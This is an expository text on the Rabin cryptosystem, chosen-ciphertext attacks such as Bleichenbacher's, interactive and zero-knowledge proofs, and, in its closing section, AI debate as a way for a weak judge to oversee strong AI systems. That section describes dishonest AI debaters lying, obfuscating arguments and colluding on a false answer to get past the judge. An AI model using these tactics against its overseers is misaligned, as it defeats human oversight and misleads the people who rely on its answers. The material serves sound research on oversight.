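Step 4 works because $k_1$ and $k$ have the same square, so $n$ divides $k_1^2 - k^2 = (k_1 - k)(k_1 + k)$. In this case $n$ divides neither bracket, so one of its prime factors divides the first and the other divides the second. Euclid's method finds the gcd quickly, even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

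The program cannot avoid giving a useful answer half the time. It sees only the square, and each of the four roots is equally likely to be the one she started from. With $n = 77$ and $k = 10$, the square is 23 and the possible answers are:

| Root returned | Root minus 10 | gcd with 77 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 77 |
| 67 | 57 | 1 |
| 45 | 35 | 7 |
| 32 | 22 | 11 |

She needs two attempts on average. If the program takes $F(n)$ steps, Rabin's bound for the whole procedure is $2F(n) + 2\log_2 n$.

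The argument still holds if the program fails on most inputs. If it finds roots for only one residue in 1,000, factoring takes about $2{,}000\,F(n)$ steps. So if factoring $n$ is infeasible, no feasible method can find square roots for even one residue in 1,000. Rabin thought this mattered commercially, because if one case in a hundred were easy, a forger could search by computer for payment instructions that fell among the easy ones.

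### The same steps as an attack

Alice's decryption procedure finds square roots modulo 77. An attacker can pick 10, square it to get 23, and ask Alice to decrypt 23. She cannot tell that he started from 10. If she returns 45, he computes $\gcd(45 - 10, 77) = 7$, divides 77 by 7 to get 11, and has her private key. Alice might return 45 without meaning to help him, for example if she takes it for a garbled message and sends it back to ask what it means.

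Menezes and colleagues describe this attack as an execution of the proof, with Alice's decryption machine in place of the hypothetical program. The proof requires only that something return square roots modulo $n$, so its steps work whether the roots come from a program or from Alice. The theorem implies that anyone who can extract roots efficiently can also find the factors. Alice can extract roots because she has the factors, and a stranger can use that ability each time she answers him.

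The Blum-Goldwasser scheme has the same weakness. An attacker can send a ciphertext whose masked blocks are all zeros, together with a square of his choice. Decryption then returns the mask, and the attacker can use the method in Chor and Goldreich's proof to get the factors from the mask's digits.

This kind of attack does less damage to RSA. Suppose an attacker wants to read the ciphertext 2790 from the earlier example with modulus 3233 and exponent 17, and Alice will decrypt anything except 2790. He multiplies it by $2^{17}$ modulo 3233 and sends her the result, 3017. She returns 130, and he halves it to get the plaintext, 65. He has read one message but does not have the key. Nobody knows how to factor $n$ by getting RSA ciphertexts decrypted. Nobody has a proof like Rabin's for RSA either, and such a proof would show how to factor $n$ this way.

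### Messages with redundancy

The usual fix is to give valid messages a recognisable pattern and have Alice reject anything else. The pattern also lets her identify which of the four roots Bob meant. In an example from Menezes and colleagues, $n = 277 \times 331 = 91{,}687$ and Bob repeats the last six bits of his message. His ten bits 1001111001 become 1001111001111001, or 40,569, and the ciphertext is 62,111. Its square roots are 69,654, 22,033, 40,569 and 51,118, and only 40,569 has the repeated bits.

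Six repeated bits are too few to stop the attack. If an attacker picks 22,033, he sends Alice the same ciphertext, 62,111. She returns 40,569, and $\gcd(40{,}569 - 22{,}033,\ 91{,}687) = 331$. Finding such a number would take him a few dozen attempts, or around $10^{19}$ with the 64 repeated bits that Menezes and colleagues give as an example. If he starts from a number that has the pattern, Alice returns that same number and he learns nothing.

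The repair also invalidates the proof. Goldwasser and Micali had made the underlying point in 1984 about any sparse set of messages, meaning one where a random number is almost never a valid message. English sentences are sparse even without added redundancy. Suppose an eavesdropper has a method that decrypts every valid message but fails on other numbers, and she tries to use it to factor $n$ by Rabin's procedure. If she squares a valid message, the method returns the message she started from. If she squares a random number, almost certainly none of the four roots is valid, and the method returns nothing. She can therefore read all of Bob's messages and still be unable to factor $n$.

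This can happen with some formats. If the redundancy consists of so many leading zeros that every message is smaller than $\sqrt{n}$, an ordinary square root of the ciphertext recovers the message, just as a cube root recovers short messages encrypted with RSA and exponent 3.

Menezes and colleagues defend the repaired scheme by assuming that anyone who decrypts must first find all four roots and then choose the valid one. They consider this assumption natural, and under it the proof works again. But the assumption restricts how the attacker works, and Rabin's proof was attractive because it covered every method. The eavesdropper who takes ordinary square roots does not follow the two stages. Her method doesn't recover a long message with repeated bits at the end, but the proof no longer rules out some other shortcut.

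### How the paradox got its name

The problem first came up with digital signatures. Alice signs a message by attaching a number that only she can produce but anyone can check with her public key. In Rabin's scheme, this number is essentially a square root of the message, so an attacker who gets Alice to sign 23 can factor her modulus as before.

Rabin recognised this danger in 1979. He had the signer add a random suffix to the message, perhaps 60 bits long, and compress the result with a publicly known function before taking the root. An attacker then has no effective control over the number whose root he receives. Rabin doubted that the threat was serious even without the suffix, because the message would still be compressed.

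Williams (1980), in *A modification of the RSA public-key encryption procedure*, described a variant of RSA for which any method of breaking the scheme would also factor the modulus with little extra work. He also argued that a signature scheme proved secure in this way can always be broken by an attacker who can choose what Alice signs. The name "paradox" comes from a 1984 paper by Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, *A "Paradoxical" Solution to the Signature Problem*, which answered his argument. The paper says that Rivest had misled Williams.

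In the journal version, *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (1988), Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest set out the argument they were refuting. A proof that forgery is as hard as factoring presumably gives a procedure that factors Alice's $n$ by calling a forging program. The attacker follows the procedure, but asks Alice for a genuine signature whenever it calls for a forgery, and so obtains the factors of $n$. Rabin's suffix avoids this only because the proof no longer applies to the modified scheme. Goldwasser and colleagues write that "breaking this equivalence was really the whole point of making the modification."

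The argument assumes that Alice can answer every request in the procedure, but Goldwasser and colleagues designed a scheme in which she cannot. It uses two functions, $x^2 \bmod n$ and $4y^2 \bmod n$. With suitable primes, a restricted set of inputs, and the sign adjusted where necessary, both functions are one-to-one. Anyone who finds an $x$ and a $y$ that give the same output can factor $n$. For example, modulo 77, $x = 9$ and $y = 1$ both give 4, so 9 and 2 are both square roots of 4, and $\gcd(9 - 2, 77) = 7$.

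Alice's public key also includes a random number $r$, called the root. In a simplified version of the scheme, she signs a message by starting from $r$ and undoing the first function for each 0 bit in the message and the second for each 1 bit. Anyone can check the signature by applying the functions forwards and seeing whether they lead back to $r$. If a forger signs another message with the same root, the two chains of values separate at the first bit where the messages differ. At that point they give an $x$ and a $y$ with the same output, which reveals the factors.

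The proof constructs a factoring program that chooses the root itself. The program picks a signature first and applies the functions forwards to compute the matching root, so it can produce genuine-looking signatures without knowing the factors. It then runs the forging program on roots it has chosen. An attacker cannot use Alice in place of the forging program, because she signs only under the root in her public key. (The full scheme uses a second modulus and gives each message a fresh root, which Alice authenticates in a separate step.) Forgery is therefore as hard as factoring, even for an attacker who chooses each message after seeing Alice's signatures on the earlier ones. A notary, who signs almost anything clients bring in, faces this kind of attacker.

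### Which proofs are impossible

Cryptographers kept repeating the paradox for encryption without stating precisely when it applied. Paillier and Villar did so in 2006, in *Trading One-Wayness against Chosen-Ciphertext Security in Factoring-Based Encryption*. They considered schemes whose public key is a single modulus, and black-box reductions, which use an attacker's program only through its inputs and outputs. They called a reduction key-preserving if, like Rabin's, it runs the attacker's program only on the modulus being factored.

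Their main theorem generalises the attack on Rabin's scheme. If a key-preserving reduction turns any method of recovering plaintexts into a factoring method, then an attacker who can get Alice to decrypt ciphertexts can factor the modulus by running the reduction and sending her the ciphertexts it needs decrypted.

It follows that no key-preserving reduction can base security against such an attacker on factoring, unless factoring is easy:

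1. Suppose there were such a reduction. It would turn any successful attacker of this kind into a factoring method.
2. Someone who can recover plaintexts without help is one such attacker, so the reduction also works with a program that recovers plaintexts.
3. By the theorem, there is an efficient attack that finds the factors by asking Alice for decryptions.
4. Give that attack to the reduction. The reduction has to answer the attack's requests for decryption itself, so it now factors $n$ without Alice.

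Paillier and Villar proved a similar result for schemes where a key-preserving reduction shows that even telling which of two messages was encrypted is as hard as factoring. An attacker on such a scheme can find the factors by asking only whether a given ciphertext contains a given plaintext.

These theorems do not cover reductions that use other moduli. Paillier and Villar ruled those out too, assuming that the key generator is "non-malleable", meaning that the ability to factor other moduli from the same generator does not help anyone factor $n$. A generator that produced products of varying numbers of primes would be malleable, because someone who wanted to factor 77 could ask for the factors of $1{,}001 = 77 \times 13$. Paillier and Villar conjectured that most generators in use are non-malleable but did not prove it.

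These results rule out certain proofs but do not break the schemes, which may still be secure. One example, Rabin-SAEP, adds padding to Rabin's function using a hash function, which scrambles its input into a string of fixed length. It has a proof based on factoring in the same idealised model as OAEP. In that model, the reduction supplies the hash function's values and has a record of which ones the attacker requests. It could do neither if Alice and the attacker each computed the function themselves. Paillier and Villar showed that no key-preserving reduction can replace that proof when an actual hash function is used, whichever one is chosen.

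### Chosen-ciphertext security

In the modern definition, the adversary in the two-message game may also request the decryption of any ciphertext except the one he has to identify, both before and after he receives it. The scheme is secure against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attacks if every efficient adversary's advantage is still negligible. A weaker version allows decryptions only before the adversary receives the ciphertext he has to identify.

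Goldwasser and Micali's scheme fails the adaptive version, because anyone can turn a ciphertext into a different one for the same bit. With modulus 77, an adversary who wants to know which bit the ciphertext 24 encrypts can multiply it by the square 4 and submit the result, 19, for decryption.

Moni Naor and Moti Yung achieved the weaker version in 1990. Alice publishes two independent keys. Bob encrypts his message under both and attaches a proof that reveals only that the two ciphertexts contain the same message. In the security proof, the reduction receives one of the moduli without its factors and generates the other key itself, which lets it decrypt whatever the adversary submits. An attacker who tries to run the reduction with Alice's help fails, because the reduction's queries use a second key that is not hers.

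Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon formulated the adaptive version in 1991 and proposed that senders prove they know the plaintext. An adversary who already knows the plaintext gains nothing from having the ciphertext decrypted. Paillier and Villar credit Dolev, Dwork and Naor, whose paper appeared the same year, with the first encryption scheme that meets the full definition if factoring is hard. That scheme also uses several keys.

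These constructions were too slow for ordinary use, but Ronald Cramer and Victor Shoup published a practical scheme in 1998. According to *Some RSA-Based Encryption Schemes with Tight Security Reduction*, it relies on the decision Diffie-Hellman assumption, which concerns the difficulty of a problem about powers modulo a prime rather than factoring. Cramer (2001) presented further schemes in *Universal Hash Proofs and a Paradigm for Adaptive Chosen Ciphertext Secure Public-Key Encryption*. One of them, like Goldwasser and Micali's, relies on the difficulty of recognising quadratic residues, and its proof does not need an idealised hash function.

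In *Practical Chosen Ciphertext Secure Encryption from Factoring* (2009), Dennis Hofheinz and Eike Kiltz reached the same goal with a practical scheme that assumes only that factoring is hard. They built it from the Blum-Goldwasser scheme. Their public key has only one modulus but also includes other values, which the reduction can choose as needed. Paillier and Villar had identified such additions to the public key as a way around their theorems.

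### Bleichenbacher's attack

Whether this matters in practice depends on whether attackers can get ciphertexts decrypted. In 1996, Menezes and colleagues wrote that when attackers cannot, cryptographers typically regard such an attack as a theoretical weakness that nobody can directly exploit. Two years later, Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker only needs to know whether decryption produced a correctly formatted message, without seeing the message itself. Some web servers revealed this in their error messages.

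The servers used version 1.5 of PKCS #1, a padding standard that had no security proof. Every padded message begins with the bytes 0 and 2, so a correctly formatted message is a number in a known range. The attacker multiplies the target ciphertext by $s^e$, which multiplies the padded message by $s$ modulo $n$, and sends the result to the server. If the server accepts the format, the attacker learns that this product also lies in that range.

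For a small example, let $n = 3233$ and suppose a message is valid if it lies between 2000 and 2999. The hidden message is 2100. The server rejects the multipliers 2, 3, 4 and 5 but accepts 6, because $6 \times 2100 = 12{,}600$ leaves a remainder of 2901 when divided by 3233. The attacker can work out that only messages from 2000 to 2116 or from 2489 to 2655 give a valid result when multiplied by 6, so this one acceptance cuts the possibilities from 1,000 to 284. He chooses further multipliers in the same way until a single message remains.

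Bleichenbacher estimated that the attack needs about a million chosen ciphertexts for a 1024-bit modulus, and his experiments took between 300,000 and 2 million. The attack recovers one message without revealing the private key. But that message is typically the secret that protects a web session, so an attacker who recorded the session earlier can decrypt it.

Developers changed server software to hide the result of the format check, but researchers kept finding ways to recover it. In the DROWN attack of 2016, an attacker recorded about 1,000 modern connections, sent about 40,000 queries to a server that still accepted an obsolete protocol, and could then decrypt one of the recorded connections after further offline computation. In 2017 Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young found that almost a third of the 100 most popular websites were still vulnerable to variants of the original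 attack. They demonstrated the attack by signing a message with the private key of Facebook's website.

Padding with a security proof can fail in a similar way. Manger's 2001 paper *A Chosen Ciphertext Attack on RSA Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding (OAEP)* describes an attack on the standardised form of OAEP that recovers a plaintext in a little over $\log_2 n$ queries, or just over 1,000 for a 1024-bit modulus. Bleichenbacher's attack needed about a thousand times as many. Manger's attack works if the server distinguishes a decrypted number that is too large from any other error. The security proof for OAEP assumes that the adversary gets the same refusal for every invalid ciphertext, so it does not cover an adversary who can tell the errors apart.

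A correct proof protects only against the adversary described in its definition. Rabin's theorem is correct, but its adversary is an eavesdropper who never gets anything decrypted. Letting the adversary submit ciphertexts for decryption was a large improvement, but the definition must still specify everything the server reveals, and it usually omits the server's response time. In 2023 Hubert Kario reported that several widely used cryptographic libraries still took slightly different times to process valid and invalid padding, which was enough to carry out Bleichenbacher's attack 25 years after its publication.

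## Interactive proofs: how a weak verifier can check a strong prover

Naor and Yung's scheme relies on a proof that reveals nothing except that a claim is true. Proofs of this kind grew out of mental poker, where the players had to reveal the factors of their moduli for the final check. Goldwasser said in her talk that this raised the question of whether a player could prove she had followed the rules without revealing the factors. Answering it required a definition of what a proof reveals and a new definition of proof.

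The 1982 work already used randomness and interaction. Goldwasser told Communications of the ACM that simulation was a method of proof in the encryption paper and became part of the definition in the later work.

### Proofs as conversations

The class NP consists of the claims with short proofs that an efficient program can check. For example, the string "7 × 11" proves that 77 is a product of two primes. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, described such proofs as ones that can be "written down in a book". They wanted to include proofs that a lecturer explains in class, where listeners can ask questions, whereas a book's author has to answer every possible question in advance.

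An interactive proof is a protocol between a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier who runs in polynomial time and can toss coins. They exchange messages about a claim, and then the verifier accepts or rejects it. The protocol must meet two conditions:

- Completeness: if the claim is true and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts, except with negligible probability.
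- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can make the verifier accept with more than negligible probability, whatever strategy he uses.

Later definitions often require only that the verifier accept true claims with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3. If the verifier repeats the protocol and takes the majority result, both error probabilities fall quickly with the number of repetitions.

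Unlike the adversary in semantic security, a cheating prover may have unlimited computing power, while the honest verifier has only limited power. The verifier doesn't need to trust the prover or know what program he runs, as long as her own coin tosses are random.

Goldreich recalls that most researchers did not understand the paper for three years, and that the conference that finally accepted it put it in a session on formal verification.

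László Babai presented a parallel definition at the same conference in 1985. According to Beame, it came from attempts to generalise NP, while the other definition came from cryptography. Babai called the prover Merlin and the verifier Arthur, and let Merlin see all of Arthur's coin tosses. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff believed that hiding the coin tosses made it possible to prove more, but Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed in 1986 that the same claims can be proved under both definitions.

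### Proving that a number is not a square

Suppose the prover claims that $y$ is a quadratic non-residue modulo $n$. He could prove it by revealing the factors of $n$, but the 1985 paper gives a protocol in which he keeps them:

1. The verifier picks a random number $r$ and tosses a coin. She sends $r^2$ modulo $n$ for heads and $y r^2$ modulo $n$ for tails.
2. The prover says which of the two she sent.
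3. If he is wrong, she rejects the claim.

With $n = 77$, $y = 6$ and $r = 3$, the verifier sends either $r^2 = 9$ or $yr^2 = 54$. The prover finds that 9 is a square modulo 77 and 54 is not, so he can tell how the verifier's coin landed. When $y$ is a non-residue, multiplying it by a square always gives another non-residue, so a prover who can recognise squares never makes a mistake.

Now suppose the claim is false, with $y = 4$. The verifier then sends a square whether the toss is heads or tails. If the prover receives 36, it could be $6^2$ or $4 \times 3^2$. Four values of $r$ produce 36 after heads and four produce it after tails, so the prover has only a one-in-two chance of naming the toss, even with unlimited computing power. He passes 20 rounds with probability $2^{-20}$, or one in 1,048,576, and 30 rounds with probability about one in a billion. The verifier can also send all her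 numbers at once, as in the original protocol.

Her message is an encryption of the coin toss under the Goldwasser-Micali scheme, with $n$ and $y$ as the public key. Anyone who knows the factors of $n$ can decrypt the message if $y$ is a suitable non-residue, but if $y$ is a square, the ciphertext contains no information about the toss.

### Zero knowledge

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a claim is true and gives her nothing else that she could not have computed alone. The formal definition requires a simulator for every efficient verifier, including one who breaks the rules. When the claim is true, the simulator must efficiently produce conversations that nobody can efficiently distinguish from real ones. The non-residue protocol meets this requirement for an honest verifier, because she already knows the answer she will hear. But Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989)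 point out in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* that a dishonest verifier could send a number of her own choosing and learn whether it is a square, and they give a more elaborate protocol that prevents this.

Their protocol for proving that a number is a square is simpler. Suppose the prover knows that 10 is a square root of 23 modulo 77. In each round he picks a random $r$ and sends $u = r^2$, and the verifier asks for a root of either $u$ or $23u$. He answers $r$ or $10r$. If 23 were not a square, $u$ and $23u$ could not both be squares, so he would fail at least half the time. A simulator that doesn't know the root can guess the question first, pick a random answer $w$, and compute $u = w^2$ or $u = w^2/23$. If it guesses wrong, it starts the round again. A cheating prover cannot do this, because he has to send $u$ before he hears the question.

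In *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson extended zero knowledge to every claim in NP, assuming that secure encryption exists. Their protocol uses probabilistic encryption.

### IP = PSPACE

For several years, researchers knew few interactive proofs for claims outside NP. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992), in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, recall that theorists believed interaction added little and did not expect interactive proofs that something is absent. For example, if one can colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, the colouring itself is a short proof. If no such colouring exists, nobody knows a short written proof that works for every network. Fortnow and Sipser had even constructed an artificial setting where programs can consult an extra source of answers and some claims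 of this kind have no interactive proof.

Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* describes how the belief collapsed within a month. On 27 November 1989, Noam Nisan announced an interactive proof for a hard counting problem, but it needed several provers who could not communicate with each other. On 13 December, Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Nisan announced that one prover was enough. Their result also covered proofs of absence. More than a dozen people probably tried to extend it, and on 26 December Adi Shamir announced that he had succeeded.

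Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, proves that the problems with interactive proofs (IP) are exactly those that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes (PSPACE). PSPACE contains all of NP. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Lecture 14*, note that a randomised verifier with one prover can therefore decide as much as a game between two clever players, a comparison that matters for AI debate.

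One half of the theorem is fairly easy to prove. A program with polynomial memory can go through every possible conversation one at a time, reusing the same memory, and compute the best chance any prover has of convincing the verifier. The other half requires an interactive proof for every problem in PSPACE.

### The sum-check protocol

The main tool for building these proofs is the sum-check protocol, which lets a prover convince a verifier of the value of a very long sum. The sum adds up a polynomial's values over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. With 100 variables, it has $2^{100}$ terms, or about $10^{30}$.

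A prover can use such sums to show that a logical formula has no solutions. To turn the formula into a polynomial, one replaces "not A" with $1 - A$ and "A and B" with $A \times B$. The polynomial is then 1 when the variables satisfy the formula and 0 when they don't, so the sum counts the solutions and is zero when there are none.

For a small example, let $g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 2x_1x_2$, with all arithmetic modulo 97. The four values of $g$ are 0, 0, 1 and 3, and the prover claims that they add up to 4.

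1. The prover adds up $g$ over both values of $x_2$, leaving $x_1$ as a variable, and sends the result, $4x_1$.
2. The verifier sets $x_1$ to 0 and to 1 and gets $0 + 4 = 4$, which matches the claim. She picks a random challenge, 5, and computes $4 \times 5 = 20$.
3. The prover now has to show that $g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 20$. He sends $g(5, x_2)$, which is $5 + 10x_2$.
4. The verifier sets $x_2$ to 0 and to 1 and gets $5 + 15 = 20$, which matches again. She picks another challenge, 7, and computes $5 + 10 \times 7 = 75$.
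5. She calculates $g(5, 7) = 5 + 2 \times 5 \times 7 = 75$ herself and accepts.

Each round removes one variable. The verifier evaluates $g$ only once, at the end, so 100 variables take 100 short rounds.

If the prover claims that the sum is 5, he cannot send $4x_1$, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. He might send $5x_1$. Two different polynomials of degree 1 agree at one point at most, and these agree only at 0, so any other challenge leaves him with another false claim to defend. If the challenge is 5, he has to show that $g(5, 0) + g(5, 1)$ is 25, and he might send $5 + 15x_2$. At the challenge 7 this gives 110, which is 13 modulo 97. The verifier calculates that $g(5, 7)$ is 75 and rejects.

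The prover succeeds with a false claim only if a challenge happens to be a point where his polynomial equals the true one. Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, bounds the probability of this by the sum of the degrees of $g$ in each variable, divided by the size of the number system. Here the bound is $2/97$, or about 2%. With 100 variables of degree 3 and a 20-digit prime in place of 97, the bound is less than one in $10^{16}$.

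The verifier also has to check the degree of each polynomial. Otherwise the prover could send one that equals 1 at 0 and $4x_1$ everywhere else. Its values at 0 and 1 would add up to 5, and the prover could continue truthfully after any challenge other than 0.

### From counting to games

Shamir had to handle statements in which "for every" and "there is" alternate. Questions about games have this form, such as whether for every move by one player there is a reply that wins. In the polynomial, "there is" becomes a sum over 0 and 1, and "for every" becomes a product.

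For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are bits, the polynomial $x_1x_2 + (1 - x_1)(1 - x_2)$ is 1 when they are equal and 0 when they differ. The statement "for every $x_1$ there is an equal $x_2$" becomes $(1 + 0)(0 + 1) = 1$, which is nonzero, so the statement is true. The statement "there is an $x_2$ equal to every $x_1$" becomes $1 \times 0 + 0 \times 1 = 0$, so it is false.

Each product can double the degree, so after 100 of them the prover might have to send a polynomial with about $2^{100}$ coefficients. Shamir solved this by repeatedly replacing the variables with fresh copies, so that none passes through more than two products. The degrees then stay small enough for the verifier to read the polynomials.

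### What the theorem assumes

The claim must be precise enough to write down as a string, and some program must be able to determine whether it is true using polynomial memory. One example is the claim that a particular formula has no solution. The claim that something is good advice would qualify only if someone first defined good advice in those terms.

The verifier must also carry out every check correctly. Suppose the prover in the example claims that the sum is 5 but then sends the correct polynomials, $4x_1$ and $5 + 10x_2$. Only the first check fails, because the first polynomial gives a sum of 4, not 5. If the verifier misses this failure, every later check succeeds and she accepts a false claim. The 2% bound covers unlucky challenges but not the verifier's mistakes. Repeating the protocol doesn't help if she makes the same mistake each time, and a prover who knows her weaknesses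 can make the failure occur in a check she will get wrong.

The verifier's coins must be unpredictable. In the non-residue protocol, she has to keep them secret, since a prover who saw the toss could repeat it. In the sum-check protocol, she announces each challenge, but only after the prover has sent his polynomial. If he knew that the first challenge would be 5, he could claim a sum of 5 and send $76 + 47x_1$. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 199, which is 5 modulo 97, and its value at 5 is 311, which is 20 modulo 97. From then on he could tell the truth and pass every check. Shamir's protocol also uses only public coins, so the theorem doesn't require secret ones.

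The theorem also allows the honest prover enormous computing power. With 100 variables, he must add about $10^{30}$ terms to compute the first polynomial alone. Polynomial memory is enough for the prover in any interactive proof, but the computation can take exponential time. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a polynomial-time prover can convince anyone of a true claim.

Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum later designed interactive proofs in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in almost linear time. Goldreich writes that he, Goldwasser and Micali had considered the idea in the mid-1980s but could not find an appealing example. Practical systems often combine the sum-check protocol with cryptographic commitments, which fix the prover's values in advance without revealing them. ZKProof (2020) explains that this can make the proofs short and zero-knowledge,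 but they are then sound only against a cheating prover with limited computing power.

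## AI debate as an interactive proof

AI debate is a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, usually a person. Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for tasks whose results people cannot check unaided. Each system is rewarded for winning, and the three researchers hoped that telling the truth would be the best way to win. Like an interactive proof, debate lets a weak party check a strong one, but the judge relies on a second strong party to find the errors.

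Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The game continues until one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears only one of the relevant lines of argument. Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they regard whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

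For its theoretical analysis, "AI safety via debate" replaces the judge with a polynomial-time program. If Alice makes one statement and Bob makes one reply, Alice wins when there is a statement such that, for every reply, the program accepts her case. With polynomially many turns, "there is" and "for every" alternate as they do in Shamir's theorem about interactive proofs, and optimal play settles any question in PSPACE. The proof takes two lines because theorists already knew that alternating quantifiers of this kind cover all of PSPACE.

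### Halving the argument

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method by counting primes. There are 18 primes below 64, but suppose Alice claims 19. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 19, so at least one is false. Bob picks a half that he says is false, and Alice divides that half in the same way:

| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
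| 0 to 63 | 19 | 18 |
| 32 to 63 | 8 | 7 |
| 48 to 63 | 4 | 3 |
| 48 to 55 | 2 | 1 |
| 48 to 51 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 to 51 | 1 | 0 |
| 51 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and check at the end that $51 = 3 \times 17$. For numbers up to $2^{100}$, the debate takes 100 rounds, and the judge still tests only one number.

Bob has to know which half is false each time. If he chose by tossing a coin, he would reach the false claim about 51 only once in 64 debates, and with $2^{100}$ numbers he would almost never reach the false one. The sum-check protocol can rely on random challenges, but its verifier has to evaluate the polynomial at values such as 5 and 7, which a yes-or-no variable cannot take. To do that, she needs a formula for the whole computation.

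Nobody has a formula for human judgment, so theorists model it as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. A proof relativises if it still works when everyone can consult an arbitrary oracle. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that the debate theorem relativises and Shamir's theorem does not, so a second debater makes up for the missing formula.

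Debate gives a weaker guarantee than an interactive proof, which is sound against any prover, regardless of its goals or computing power. Chen and colleagues point out that debate requires two equally capable systems with the right incentives, one of which is truthful. If both systems prefer the same false answer, the debate has no way to expose it.

### The 2018 image experiment

Irving and colleagues tested debate on a small scale with handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise a digit from a few random pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debate, one player named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. Accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four, even though the honest player had to beat all nine possible lies. When the liar did not have to commit to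 one digit in advance, accuracy was only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

The players could not lie about the pixels, and they were search programs that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move and tested them on the judge. The experiment therefore measures nearly optimal play with reliable evidence. It does not show whether training would produce such play or whether people would judge it well.

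### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020 Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate with Paul Christiano, described a problem found in experiments with people. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into hard pieces, so that both sides know the argument contains a flaw but neither can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Barnes's example, which uses the same hard problem as RSA.

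Suppose $n$ is the product of two large secret primes, and Alice claims that $n$ is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of $n$. Bob knows this is false, because a quick randomised test shows that $n$ is composite without finding a factor. But to choose an interval that contains a factor, he would have to know roughly where one lies. If $n$ has 200 digits, each guess is little better than random, and after many rounds he will almost certainly be disputing a number that does not divide $n$.

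A judge who could run the primality test would not need this debate. The example represents questions where a capable system has good reasons to think a claim is false but cannot show those reasons to the judge. The 2018 theorem avoids the problem only because its debaters have unlimited computing power and can factor $n$.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one who uses exponentially many. The protocols also cover computations that involve chance. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate one of them, in which Alice writes out a computation bit by bit:

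1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1.
2. She and Bob each contribute a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and keep the fractional part, so neither controls the result. If it is no larger than Alice's probability, the bit is 1.
3. Bob can stop the debate and dispute her probability. Otherwise they go on to the next bit.
4. If he stops it, the judge samples the disputed step many times and rules against Alice if her number was too far out.

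The judge examines at most one step, however long the computation is. The theorem assumes a limit $K$ on how strongly small errors in the oracle's probabilities can affect the final answer. Under that assumption, an honest Alice with a true claim wins with probability at least 2/3, whatever Bob does. The number of samples depends on $K$ rather than on the length of the argument, but with the stated constants, the judge would have to sample the step millions of times even for $K = 1$.

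This protocol defeats the obfuscated argument about primes because Alice has to write the whole argument down. For $n = 3233$ she would have to list every division, and Bob could read the list and stop at 53. For a 200-digit number, the list would be too long to write. The rule also excludes honest arguments that are too long to write out. In their 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this rule to requiring a programmer to document every detail of a large program before anyone questions any of it.

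### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol again divides the argument, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into $q$ subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks he is wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and they debate that subclaim. At the end, the judge's answer replaces Bob's estimate. Alice gains in proportion to his error if she named its direction correctly, and loses as much if she did not.

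Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which. Bob can say that one of them is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random, his estimate is too low by 0.1 nine times in ten and too high by 0.9 one time in ten. These errors cancel out, so on average she gains nothing by betting in either direction unless she knows which subclaim is false.

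Bob can also express doubt about sound arguments, so the theorem requires an honest Alice's argument to be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, when each subclaim has a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion depends on the majority, then $\rho = 4$. If the conclusion requires all of $q$ subclaims to be true, then $\rho = q$. An exhaustive search for factors requires every subclaim to be true, so Alice would need a different argument even if the number really were prime.

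For a debate of depth $d$, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is $\rho$-stable, she can secure an average payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any Bob.
- For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff, over all the questions, to $\Pr[\text{her answer is correct}]/\rho^{d+1} + \eta$. The smaller $\eta$ is, the more computation he needs.

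Bob's computation also grows by a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is about a billion for ten, so Alice can use only a few subclaims at a time. The second result gives a suitable Bob only after Alice has fixed her strategy. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player leads and the other responds.

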